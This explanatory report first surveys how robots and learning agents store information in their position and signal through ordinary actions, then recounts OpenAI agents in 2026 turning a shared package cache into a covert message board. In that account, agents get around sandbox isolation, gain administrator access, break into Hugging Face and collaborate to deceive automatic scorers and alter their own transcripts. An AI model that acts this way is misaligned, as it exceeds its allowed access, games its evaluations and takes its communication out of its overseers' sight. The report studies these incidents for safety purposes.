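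The best robot without internal memory reached the correct destination in 71.7% of trials, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best robots with internal memory, one for each of two forms of memory, did so in 92.8% and 96.3% of trials. Most of the errors made by the robot without internal memory came from one pair of signs, left then right, after which it often turned left twice.

After two signs on the right, the memoryless robot ended up near the right wall of the first corridor. It made a tight right turn, entered the second corridor on its right side, and turned right again. After a right sign followed by a left one, it moved right and then back to the middle. It still turned right at the first junction, but more widely, so it came out on the left side of the second corridor and turned left at the next junction. The robot's position and heading as it reached the first junction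 therefore determined both turns.

Position lasts as a memory only if the robot does not drift. After small disturbances, the evolved robots' ordinary reactions to the walls pulled them back towards one of four routes. Carvalho and Nolfi could predict the destination with 84% accuracy from the robot's position and heading 40 centimetres before the first junction.

The researchers then moved robots from one route to another. The memoryless robot went to the destination that matched its new position in 98% of cases, even though it had seen signs for a different one. So did the best robot with the simpler form of internal memory, which means its position determined where it went even though it could store the signs internally. Its internal memory helped by bringing it into a more consistent position before it reached the signs, which made its response to them more reliable.

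The robot with the more complex network did have a backup memory of its route. After Carvalho and Nolfi moved it, it returned to the original route in 60% of cases. The rate fell to 20% when they also held it still for one second, and to zero when they held it for three seconds.

These results are stronger than those for the trails on the grid, because Carvalho and Nolfi changed what the position recorded and the robots acted on the change. The results also suggest how writing and reading can develop together. A robot that starts its turn a little before the junction turns more smoothly, so evolution favours it even though it has not yet solved the memory problem. Later generations can start earlier still, until the turn effectively begins at the signs. Every stage is useful by itself, whereas setting a bit helps only if the agent also reads it. But because the robots evolved, the experiments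 do not show that a reinforcement learner would develop this behaviour in the same way.

### Trying to prevent it

A designer who wants a robot to develop internal memory might try to keep it from storing information in its position. Carvalho and Nolfi tried this in two ways. They first narrowed the corridors to 29 centimetres for a robot 17 centimetres wide, which left it little room to choose a side. Most robots then learned to reach only one of the four destinations. Even with the more complex memory networks, only two of the ten experiments produced a robot that could reach three.

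Carvalho and Nolfi also evolved robots while randomly shoving them. Every 50 milliseconds, each robot had a 15% chance of being pushed 3 to 9 centimetres sideways and turned by up to 15 degrees. The shoves ruined the memoryless strategy, but robots with internal memory also did much worse than those that had evolved undisturbed, even when tested without shoves.

When the experimenters shoved the robots in only half the trials, the results improved. The best robot stored its route both in its position and internally, and it usually recovered from being moved, even after being held still for three seconds. In these experiments, the robots developed good internal memory when they could still use their position some of the time, while blocking external memory completely did not push evolution towards internal memory.

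Researchers who test robot memory also have to account for what a robot's position can reveal. In a colour-matching task in *Gated Memory Policy* (2026), a simulated robot arm lifts a cube, pauses for two seconds and then puts it down. The designers varied most of the arm's positions in the demonstrations but kept the pausing position fixed "to avoid information leakage" to a policy without memory. If the arm had paused closer to the correct bin, its position could have given the answer away. The designers also made the starting and ending positions different so that a robot could tell without memory whether it had finished.

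A robot can use its position in this way only if it can move appropriately while the cue is available, or remember the cue until it moves. *T4CT* (2026) examines demonstrations of robot tasks in which memory determines where to reach. Once the robot's earlier actions have left a trace in the scene, its next movement can be predicted from its current state. But a robot acting by itself still needs memory to produce that trace. The road sign problem is easier in this respect, because the robot can start moving towards the correct wall while it still sees the light.

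### Following information through the environment

Carvalho and Nolfi showed that position controlled where their robots went. A different approach is to measure how much information passes through an agent's surroundings. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Tracking Information Flow through the Environment*, do this with mutual information, the quantity I that also appears in the artifact theorem:

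I(*X*; *Y*) = H(*X*) − H(*X* | *Y*)

Here H(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X*, in bits, and H(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once *Y* is known. If *X* is equally likely to have any of four values, H(*X*) is 2 bits. If *Y* reveals the value, I(*X*; *Y*) is also 2 bits. If *Y* only narrows it down to two equally likely values, I(*X*; *Y*) is 1 bit.

Klyubin and colleagues tested whether an agent could pass information through its environment by erasing its memory partway through a run. Without that step, a correlation between the agent's past and its present memory could simply reflect what it had stored internally. They placed an agent with a few internal states at the centre of an infinite, otherwise empty grid, next to the source of a signal that weakened with distance. The agent could sense only which neighbouring square had the strongest signal, and it could move north, east,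 south or west. They set its memory to a random state, *M*₀, at the start, reset it to a fixed state after 15 steps, and measured the mutual information I(*M*₀; *M*₃₀) after 30 steps. Since the reset erased the memory, any information about *M*₀ in *M*₃₀ must have come back from the environment.

Evolution found controllers that could recover the information. The agents could change nothing in this world except their own position, so they had to store the information there. An agent with four states could walk in a different direction for each one. After the reset, the signal would be strongest on the side facing the centre, which would show the agent which way it had gone. One reading has only four possible values, so an agent would have to move and combine several readings to recover more than 2 bits. Klyubin and colleagues compare this to going to sleep in a particular room as a reminder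 of what to do on waking.

This is a cleaner measurement than the comparison of large and small agents on the grid. But evolution selected the controllers for the amount of information they recovered, so the experiment shows only that an agent can use its position as memory, not that it would start doing so while pursuing another goal. Carvalho and Nolfi's robots are better evidence that an agent would, because they were selected only for getting close to the right destination.

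Klyubin and colleagues used the same method to measure stigmergy between two agents. They added a box that the first agent could push. After 15 steps they removed this agent and put a second one at the centre, with its memory in a fixed state. Only the position of the box could carry information from the first agent to the second. Neither agent had a dedicated sensor for the box, but the box gave off the same signal as the source and so changed the readings around it.

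The pair communicated at most 1 bit when the first agent began at a random place in an 11 × 11 area, and more when it always began at the centre. Nearly all successful pairs used the same code, in which the first agent either left the box in the middle or pushed it in a straight line north, east, south or west. Sometimes the second agent also picked up information about where the first had started, although evolution had rewarded the pair only for passing on the contents of the first agent's memory.

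## Agents that signal to each other through ordinary actions

Klyubin and colleagues' agents communicated by pushing a box, but evolution had selected them for doing so. Most teams of learning agents earn reward only for their task. If one agent knows something its teammates need but can't send messages, it may still be able to inform them through its actions, which researchers call implicit communication. The survey *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two difficulties. Teammates have to work out which actions carry a signal, and an action that also has to inform them may serve the task less well.

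### Two routes and two doors

Suppose two agents, a sender and a receiver, share a reward of 1 if the receiver opens the correct one of two doors. Each door is correct half the time, and only the sender knows which one it is. The sender has to go to a post elsewhere and can take a left or a right route, which are equally good. The receiver watches it go and then opens a door.

Let *a* be the probability that the sender takes the left route when the left door is right, and *b* the probability that it does so when the right door is right. Let *c* be the probability that the receiver opens the left door after seeing the left route, and *d* the probability after seeing the right route. Their chance of success is

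½ + ½(*a* − *b*)(*c* − *d*)

This is the same formula as for the lamp in the T-maze, but now each of two agents has to learn one half. If the sender takes the route on the same side as the correct door and the receiver opens the door on that side, both differences are 1 and the pair always succeeds. The opposite code works just as well, because both differences are then −1. The task favours neither code, so which one a pair adopts depends on chance events early in training.

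A pair may also never develop a code because, as with the lamp, sending signals and interpreting them are each useless without the other. Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes*, discuss this trap, called a babbling equilibrium, in a game where signalling can reduce the sender's reward. The sender knows which of two equally likely messages it should convey, and it earns 4, 3 or 0 points depending on its action. The pair earns a further ζ points if the receiver guesses the message. If the sender always takes the 4-point action, the receiver can only guess at random, and the pair averages 4 + ζ/2. If the sender uses the 4-point action for one message and the 3-point action for the other, and the receiver knows this code, the average is 3.5 + ζ, which is higher when ζ is more than 1.

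An agent with two equally good routes can signal through its choice of route without losing any reward. Sokota and colleagues build on this by training an agent to act as unpredictably as it can while still doing well. They then let the message determine the agent's choices without changing how often it takes each action. Their agents sent complete black-and-white images through games of Pong with little or no loss of score. The researchers engineered this result by giving both agents the policy and the coding method.

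The receiver also has to be able to see a difference. Wu, Chen and Gündüz (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, assume that it sees only the states that result from the sender's actions. They prove that the greatest rate at which the sender can communicate reliably is the maximum, over all its policies, of

I(*X*; *S*⁺ | *S*)

where *X* is the action, *S* the state in which the sender takes it and *S*⁺ the next state. The rate generally falls if the sender must also earn a certain amount of reward. If the receiver in the door example saw the sender only once it had reached its post, the two routes would look the same and the rate would be zero.

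### Showing that an action is a message

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish two requirements for communication: positive signalling, where the sender's message depends on what it observes or does, and positive listening, where the message changes the receiver's behaviour. In the door example, there is positive signalling if *a* and *b* differ and positive listening if *c* and *d* differ. Even if the sender took the left route every time the left door was correct, the pair would succeed only half the time if the receiver ignored the route.

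Lowe and colleagues found that trained agents signalled without listening to each other. Two agents played a series of one-round games with random payoffs, which both could see, and exchanged messages before acting. The messages predicted the senders' next actions. The researchers then trained new agents while replacing every message with a random one before it arrived. The table shows how well the messages agents originally sent predicted the senders' actions, with 0 meaning not at all.

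| Training | 2 actions each | 4 actions each | 8 actions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Messages scrambled before arrival | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| No training of the message output | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Scrambling the messages made no clear difference, so the agents cannot have developed these signals because they were useful. The signals arose because the same network layers produced both an agent's messages and its actions. As those layers learned to sort games by the best action, the messages came to reflect that sorting too. When Lowe and colleagues varied the message an agent received, its choice of action hardly changed in 89% of the smallest games and in nearly all of the largest.

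An experimenter can test whether the receiver is listening by changing only the message. In the door example, this could mean making the sender take the other route while keeping the correct door the same, then checking whether the receiver switches doors. Carvalho and Nolfi tested memory in much the same way by moving their robots. Lowe and colleagues caution against simply deleting messages after training, because a network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the messages were useless. Swapping one familiar route for another largely avoids that problem.

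### Pursuers that respond to one another

In *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, Grupen, Lee and Selman (2022) looked for implicit signals in a game where three pursuers chase a faster evader. An agent that leaves the playing area on one side reappears on the other. The pursuers received a reward of 50 for a capture and lost 0.1 for every step without one. They had no message channel and no reward for influencing each other, but each could see where all the others were.

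Pursuers that started out slower than the evader never caught it, so they had no successes to learn from. Grupen and colleagues therefore used two curricula, or planned sequences of training. The first started the pursuers at 1.2 times the evader's speed and gradually slowed them down. The second had them begin by running straight at the evader, so that they gained experience of catching it individually before they had to work together. The curricula worked only when combined. Pursuers trained with the first alone succeeded occasionally but did not improve consistently, and those trained with the second alone made no progress.

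The team trained with both curricula could catch an evader twice as fast as itself. Three other teams failed once their speed dropped to 0.8 of the evader's. One ran straight at the evader, one followed a programmed plan to surround it, and one had the same training as the successful team, but its members could not see each other. This last team learned to attack from fixed directions and could not adjust, so seeing teammates helped.

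Grupen and colleagues measured signalling as the mutual information between one pursuer's action and another's at the next step. The successful team reached 0.375 bits per step, while the others reached at most 0.15. However, the score also rose somewhat at low speeds for the pursuers that ran straight at the evader and ignored each other. These pursuers sometimes formed a triangle around the evader by accident, which made their movements look coordinated. Grupen and colleagues call this "phantom coordination". Agents that react to the same evader can move in related ways without reacting to each other.

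The measure can also miss real listening. Lowe and colleagues give the example of an agent that always uses its partner's message but responds to it differently depending on the payoffs. Averaged over many games, its actions may appear unrelated to the messages.

Any signalling between the pursuers arose without a reward for it, although they needed a lot of help to learn the chase. Grupen and colleagues define an implicit signal as one that comes from an agent's physical position and that other agents detect, which is a much lower standard than a code. No pursuer had private knowledge comparable to knowing the right door. A pursuer may move left because its teammate is on the right, just as a driver avoids a parked car, and the teammate's position need not stand for anything else. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the pursuers coordinated but weak evidence that they exchanged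 messages.

### Private codes in a card game

The evidence for messages is stronger in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They have to play cards in the right order, and can spend a limited supply of hints to point out all the cards of one colour or rank in another player's hand. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song et al., 2018) found that agents repurposed these hints to convey more than the rules provided for. When an agent hinted "red" or "yellow", the partner's next move was to play its newest card in over 80% of cases. The agents also sometimes tried to play cards that did not fit, apparently to tell their partner something.

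The agents learned these meanings themselves, but Foerster and colleagues gave them a built-in method for inferring hidden cards from a partner's choices. Agents with this method averaged 24.2 points. Ordinary networks with LSTM memory averaged 23.6 and 23.9 without it, so the method was not essential for playing well.

Agents have to try random actions during training, which obscures their signals and makes a code harder to learn. If the sender in the door example picks a route at random in a fifth of trials, *a* − *b* falls from 1 to 0.8, and even the best possible receiver is right only 90% of the time. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced a remedy called SAD. During training, teammates see both the action an agent takes and the one it currently rates highest.

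Codes learned in this way can be useless with anyone else. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve SAD agents separately. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with each other. One agent used a certain colour hint to tell its partner to discard its first card, while another took the same hint as an instruction to play its second. In the door example, a sender and a receiver with opposite codes would have differences of 1 and −1 and always choose the wrong door. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) describes almost this situation in a tiny version of Hanabi, where training settled on one of two codes and players with different codes failed together.

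Hu and colleagues discouraged such private codes by shuffling the colours separately for each player during training, so that "red" no longer meant the same thing to both. This raised the average score with unfamiliar partners to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also practised predicting which cards they could play. One agent still learned a private code, using a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

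Language models have less need to invent a code because they already share a language. OpenAI's agents, for example, could read one another's notes on their message board. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Despite Instructions* that some frontier models with fixed weights could also develop new shared meanings when their only feedback was whether they had succeeded.

### Rewarding influence and building a channel

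In other experiments, designers encouraged signalling directly. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an agent that earned extra reward for affecting what others did. In a game about collecting apples, it developed its own signal by moving only when apples were present, which let a teammate that could not see them know they were there.

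*Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents the Implicit Channel Protocol, in which agents communicate through "scouting" actions, such as giving a hint in Hanabi. These actions mainly reveal information, and any other effect they have on the task is small or always the same. The designers assign a message to each scouting action and give every agent the means to decode it. Training then determines what the agents communicate and when. In one version, the assignment is random from the start. In another, agents first learn with an ordinary message channel, which the designers later replace with scouting actions.

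In the Guessing Numbers game, three agents each have a digit that only the other two can see. An agent can reveal whether one of the seven segments in a teammate's digit, drawn as on a calculator display, is on or off. The hint itself carries at most one bit, but the agent can choose among 14 hints, seven for each teammate, and that choice can carry up to log₂ 14, or about 3.8 bits, which is more than enough to identify a digit. Agents using the protocol finished in 8.63 steps on average, compared with about 12.4 for agents trained by a standard method. Both averages include three steps for the final guesses, so the protocol reduced the average number of hints from about 9.4 to 5.6.

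In Revealing Goals, four agents search a 5 × 5 grid for destinations that only their teammates can see. Agents using the protocol scored 2.17 times as high as agents using the standard method.

For four-player Hanabi, Wang and colleagues added a way to send a message to each of three teammates with one hint. The sender works out a number for each teammate, adds the numbers and announces the remainder after dividing by, say, 8. If the numbers are 3, 7 and 5, the sum is 15 and the remainder is 7. The first teammate can work out the 7 and the 5 from what it sees, so it knows its own number is 3. The best run averaged 24.91 points and achieved a perfect score in 91% of games, compared with 23.81 points and 41% for SAD. These are the clearest gains from implicit communication, but the designers built the channel, so the agents did not have to discover that actions could carry messages.

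## The message board in OpenAI's package repository

Between May and July 2026, agents working on separate tasks in separate sandboxes turned OpenAI's package repository into a message board. The board grew out of a file that one agent left by accident. Nobody at OpenAI had planned for the repository to carry messages, unlike the Implicit Channel Protocol, which designers built for that purpose.

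### A stray file and a note

OpenAI gave each run its own container, an isolated environment with tools such as a command line. But many runs shared Artifactory, a JFrog product that let agents install software without contacting the internet.

On May 8, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive. The task was unintentionally impossible because the agent had no internet access. The agent spent a long time looking for a workaround and at one point tried to make Artifactory fetch the files. The attempt failed but left a file in Artifactory. Agents had already written files there, the earliest on April 20 according to OpenAI's table of events.

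The May 8 file was a by-product and carried no message, but it had two of the three properties of a channel. An agent had been able to write it, and it lasted.

On May 12, another agent in training needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, and that it could leave that agent a note in Artifactory. It wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI counts this as the first post on the message board, so the agent wrote it before any post had been answered. A simple learner in the T-maze would have little reason to leave a first signal, because pressing the switch earns no reward until something reads the lamp. An agent built on a language model can guess that other agents exist and might read a note.

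The next day, other agents exploring Artifactory for other reasons came across notes like this one. They began to post requests and replies, using their ordinary login. Some of them had problems in common. On May 13, for example, an agent in the same training experiment was looking for the same missing file.

The notes also remained after the runs that produced them had ended. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. On June 11, OpenAI began training a second experimental model, whose agents could read what agents built on earlier models had left. The board could therefore pass information from one model to another without any further training. By then it held not only requests for files but also information that had helped agents get onto the internet through Artifactory on May 26.

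Around May 26, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board. On June 27, responders traced a security alert to an evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory to post messages and to get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

### The clean-up and the new board

Late on July 4, heavy agent activity made Artifactory unavailable. Responders found that agents had administrator access, which they had gained in late June through the flaw described earlier. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI took the compromised copy offline, started a fresh one and removed the shared login from new runs. It also blocked the vulnerable routes and restricted the kinds of request that agents could make. The fresh copy contained none of the old messages. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or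 see why communication between agents mattered, so the fixes were aimed only at the break-in.

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. The main one was ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it succeeded. The next day the agents had a message board again. They could still create directories in a part of Artifactory that stores copies of outside material, and they wrote messages in the directory names.

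In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest account of what followed. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that agents set up a small board on the afternoon of July 8 and that another agent, unaware of it, started the main one that evening.

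This agent later called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It discovered that it could create directories in the cache, and made several to test whether this would help it cheat. About seven hours later, it had concluded that its task was impossible, because the flaw it was supposed to exploit could not reveal the flag. It had also noticed that many other agents were using the same copy of Artifactory. It then realised that it could use a directory name to ask them for help, and posted a message that began "zzHELP" and asked for ideas.

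The "zz" was probably there to make the message easy to find. The tool that agents normally used to read the cache listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so anything starting with "zz" came first. The order mattered because the cache eventually held about 20 million entries, and only 1.2 million of them started with "zz". Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by six hours the totals had grown to 76 agents and 1,953 messages.

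In a single run, PHASEONE10841 repeated much of what had taken several agents several days in May. It wrote something for another purpose, found that it lasted, and only later used the same method to send a message. It also learned that other agents were there because their package downloads had left entries in the cache, though nobody had meant those entries as a signal.

Deleting the messages could not undo what the model had learned. OpenAI points out that it had trained the model behind most of the July agents while the first board existed. That training may have made these agents quicker to think of messaging one another. But PHASEONE10841's seven hours of tests look more like rediscovery than recall, and a model that had never seen the first board might have built the second under the same conditions. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would have needed a version of the model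 trained without access to the board.

### What the agents used it for

Wijk and colleagues sorted the messages by their wording. The table gives their counts for July 7 to 13. The counts are approximate, because AI agents wrote most of the sorting rules and another 75,000 entries fitted none of the rules. Most of those entries were probably pieces of files.

| Kind of message | Number |
|---|---|
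| Information or ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as asking others to wait | 3,810 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 |

A directory name can hold only a limited number of characters, so agents sent a file by cutting it into pieces and creating a directory named with each piece. The 5,161 files took up 972,978 entries, or about 190 each. Agents wrote scripts to split and reassemble the files.

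Agents also used the board as external memory. Containers sometimes reset mid-run, which returned an agent's own record of its work to an earlier state, but its posts on the board remained. Agents seem to have begun backing up their notes there for this reason.

A handover on July 9 falls somewhere between memory and communication. A new agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841, but a much larger budget, introduced itself on the board. PHASEONE10841 compressed its notes and posted them so that the newcomer could take over. Although the two were separate agents, the second could carry on where the first left off, much as a single agent does after reading its own notes. The newcomer went on to direct a large share of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found that nine had received assignments that originated with it.

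As traffic grew, the list of entries became burdensome to read, and on July 10 one agent created a directory to serve as its inbox and asked others to put their replies there. Some hours later, another agent looked at an inbox like this and decided to make one too, reasoning that a list of its own messages would be shorter than the list of everyone's. In Lowe and colleagues' terms, this is good evidence of listening, because the agent's reasoning connects what it read with what it did next.

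Any agent could post under any name, and on July 13 one admitted that it had impersonated another by mistake and set off an unwanted reaction. Agents then began adding cryptographic signatures, which let a reader check that two messages came from the same sender. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures and had signed 429 messages. At least one reader seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

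Much of the discussion was about cheating. Agents with impossible tasks worked together on ways to deceive the automatic scorer into passing them, including attempts to alter the transcripts of their own actions. About 700 of them also took part in breaking into Hugging Face between July 10 and 13, mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

The board survived for another week. Later agents rediscovered it and took up signing messages. On July 19, agents built on a different model used material that earlier agents had left in the cache to regain administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages.

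### Where the habit may have come from

ExploitGym scored each agent on its own task, so an agent gained nothing by solving another agent's problem. Agents still shared their discoveries, and some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances to get information for the others. In their written reasoning, they often mentioned helping their "peers" or the "collective". The scoring does not explain this generosity, which makes it more likely that the agents learned a general habit of collaborating in training.

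OpenAI's explanation starts with how it trains its frontier models to work in teams. An agent can use an official tool to start a few helpers, divide up the work and exchange messages with them, and collaboration helps in that setting. OpenAI believes the habit carried over to runs without the tool, where agents sometimes communicated through notes in shared infrastructure. It says training then reinforced this behaviour, which probably made a message board in Artifactory a more obvious idea during the July evaluations.

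This would also explain how the agents avoided the problem that signalling and listening are each useless without the other. Training with the official tool had already taught them to write to other agents and to act on what those agents wrote, so they needed only a new place to do it.

OpenAI reviewed the agents' written reasoning from one of the training runs that contributed to the main July model, looking for unauthorized communication. The overall rate stayed roughly constant during the run, but more serious forms, such as giving other agents data they were not supposed to have, rose sharply.

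The flat rate does not fit well with the idea that reward simply made agents communicate more. Reward may instead have favoured the messages that helped most with a task, and those could often be the ones that shared something forbidden. Or agents may have had more to share as the run went on, because they were getting better at probing the systems around them. OpenAI found that this probing also increased during training and sometimes earned reward. The two trends come from a single run, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

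Nobody outside OpenAI has checked this account. Wijk and colleagues heard from one OpenAI researcher that the agents had learned to collaborate in some settings, but their agreement with the company did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

### Which agents took part

Between July 8 and 13, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the main board. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

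Agents mostly discussed difficult tasks on the board. No model in OpenAI's tests had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and tasks from this group made up 93% of those discussed. If that figure counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved, and agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700 tasks. That upper limit assumes they discussed all 198 unsolved tasks, which would bring the total to about 213.

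A task that no model has solved may still be solvable. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited through the intended flaw, which is more than the share that no model has solved. Both figures can be right, because an agent may have got the correct flag another way.

An agent with an impossible task has a motive to look for help. It also has more chances to come across the board, because it keeps going, whereas an agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops. The 93% figure reflects both effects.

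Agents were also generally more likely to join the board at higher reasoning effort, the setting for how much text a model may write while working out what to do. OpenAI used several levels, some far above what its customers can use, to measure the most its models could do. Here too, more reasoning may have helped agents work out what the directory names were for, or it may just have kept them running long enough to find the names.

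### What the investigators could not see

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They had the messages from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. Almost everything they read dated from July 7 or later, so the account of the first board in May and June is based on OpenAI's own investigation.

OpenAI had picked out the transcripts by searching. A first set of about 285 contained signs of the break-in. A second set of 1,196, which overlapped with the first, came from a search for the main board's location together with the letters "zz". This search was good at finding agents that used the board. When Wijk and colleagues tried to trace 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them, they found the exact action that had written 93 and a likely author for six more. But the search left out agents that had similar tasks and never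 touched the board, so the transcripts can show how agents joined but not what set them apart from the thousands that didn't.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, far too many for three people to read. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had been on the board. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The researchers saw no sign that these agents lied but could not rule it out. Figures such as the number of messages and the time of the first post are fairly safe from these problems, but statements about why agents acted are less so because they depend on one model's summary of another's reasoning.

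The investigators could not question the main model either, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use. For the same reason, they could not rerun the same agents with one thing changed, such as solvable tasks or a package cache that hid other agents' downloads. OpenAI later ran one comparison, in which its models broke into infrastructure far less often with the instructions and surrounding software that customers' versions use. But OpenAI changed both at once and measured break-ins, so the result cannot be used to determine what made agents start or join a message board.

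### A shared store that looks private

Two studies from November 2026 changed one condition at a time, in much simpler settings. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a short arithmetic task each and a shared store where they could save values under names. The instructions given to each agent described the store as part of its own workspace, useful for saving intermediate results, and did not mention other agents.

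Two of the agents each had half of a problem. In one case, the first had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and the second had to add up the digits of 659838, which gives 39. Both had to report the product, 1,326, but neither had the other's number. The other two agents had unrelated sums they could do alone.

The table shows the results for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, with 50 groups per condition. In each cell, the first figure comes from the original experiment and the second from a version that another researcher at the same university built separately, working from a written description.

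| Condition | Groups where a paired agent wrote to the store | Groups where an agent read another's entry | Groups where both paired agents were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared store, told to check it again | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 49 / 47 |
| Shared store, not told to check again | 28 / 23 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Private stores, told to check again | 50 / 50 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

With private stores, the agents had the same instructions and wrote just as often, but they never succeeded. This confirms that the shared store was their only way to get the answers.

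The second row is more surprising. It differs from the first only in that the researchers removed the instruction "check your workspace again before submitting", which doesn't mention other agents. Every paired agent looked at the store at the start, when it was empty. Its partner's entry usually appeared one step later, so the agent had to look again to find it. In the original experiment, which included the instruction, 99 of the 100 paired agents looked again after their partner had written, but none did once it was removed. The instruction also made GPT-6 Astra more likely to write an entry.

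Other models had trouble writing to the store. Paired agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 wrote to it in only 10 and 9 of the 50 groups and almost never succeeded. But when the researchers put the partner's value in the store beforehand, both agents gave the right answer in 48 and 50 groups.

Abrahamsson and colleagues did not measure whether an agent wrote its entry for someone else. One agent explained that it would save the result it had because it had not received the other value, and that entry could easily have been a note to itself. Agents also read one another's entries by accident. In one group, the two agents with unrelated sums both saved their answers under the name "eighth_term". One of them found the other's 77 there, decided that it was wrong and submitted its own answer of 52.

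The experiment reproduces the shift from memory to communication that OpenAI described, in a setting where it is clear what each agent could know. It does not reproduce the repurposing, because its agents were given a store for notes and told to use it, whereas OpenAI's agents had to discover that a package cache could hold notes.

### Answering a note from a stranger

The second study comes closer to that situation. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, ran groups of five agents, all copies of one model. Each agent had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions after testing each on a limited number of inputs. The researchers varied how many tests an agent could run and how many of its functions the others were also working on. They scored each agent only on its own predictions.

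In the first part, the instructions mentioned a message board but did not tell agents to use it or say who else might. The five agents had the same functions, and each could test each function eight times. Groups running on GPT-6 Astra posted about 35 messages per run, while those on some smaller models posted none. Google's Argon 4 benefited most from the board, which raised its average score from 0.629 to 0.943, where 1 is perfect. In one run, its agents asked each other to wait to test until they had agreed on a plan. In the matching run, GPT-6 Astra's agents used most of their tests before sharing anything.

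Agents kept conversations going when they found out that others had the same problem. With 16 tests per function, agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol posted 3.6 messages per run before first reading one from another agent when their functions overlapped, and 3.4 when they didn't. Afterward, they posted another 31.8 when all the functions were the same and 7.7 when none were.

Agents' need for help had a less regular effect on how much they communicated. Two models communicated most when they could make the fewest tests, as Eichhorn and colleagues had expected, but GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra posted most with 8 or 16 tests per function and less with either 4 or 32. With four tests, these two models tended to ask for general advice and often failed to notice that others were working on the same functions.

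In the second part, which had no message board, the researchers placed a file containing a request from a fictitious "Agent 006" to exchange data in a shared folder with a meaningless name. The instructions mentioned neither the folder nor any other agents. Agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra wrote messages in the folder in every run with four or eight tests per function, and they wrote more when their tasks overlapped. GPT-6 Luna's agents wrote none, although 149 of 150 came across the request. Some agents running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 judged the request irrelevant or possibly untrustworthy and ignored it.

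No agent tried to communicate when the folder was empty, so at least for these tasks and models, agents communicated only when there was a note from someone else. This helps explain why OpenAI's board grew so quickly once it had its first messages. It explains less well what happened on May 12 or the evening of July 8, when an agent with an impossible task posted a request with no earlier message to answer.

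## Search pages and session files that later agents read

OpenAI's agents deliberately left requests for help, but agents also leave information behind unintentionally because the systems they use keep records. Some shopping websites have turned agents' searches into public web pages, and a coding program saved an agent's session in files that the agent later searched for facts it had lost.

### Searches that become web pages

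BrowseComp is a test of 1,266 questions that an AI agent has to answer by searching the web. The forum post *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents?* quotes Anthropic's March 2026 description of a side effect of running the test. Some shopping sites create a permanent page for a search even if they sell nothing that matches it. Anthropic's example is a search for the date of an anonymous eighth-grader's first blog post, which produced a page with the search terms in its address. The sites seem to do this to attract visitors who search for unusual things. Search engines index the pages, so agents taking the test gradually add their queries to the web that later agents search.

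These pages have all three properties of a channel, since an agent's search creates them, they last, and other agents can find them. Even an agent that is only supposed to read can end up writing just by looking something up. The page is on a shop's website, so resetting the agent's environment after the episode doesn't remove it. Package downloads left similar traces in OpenAI's cache, but only agents with access to the cache could see them.

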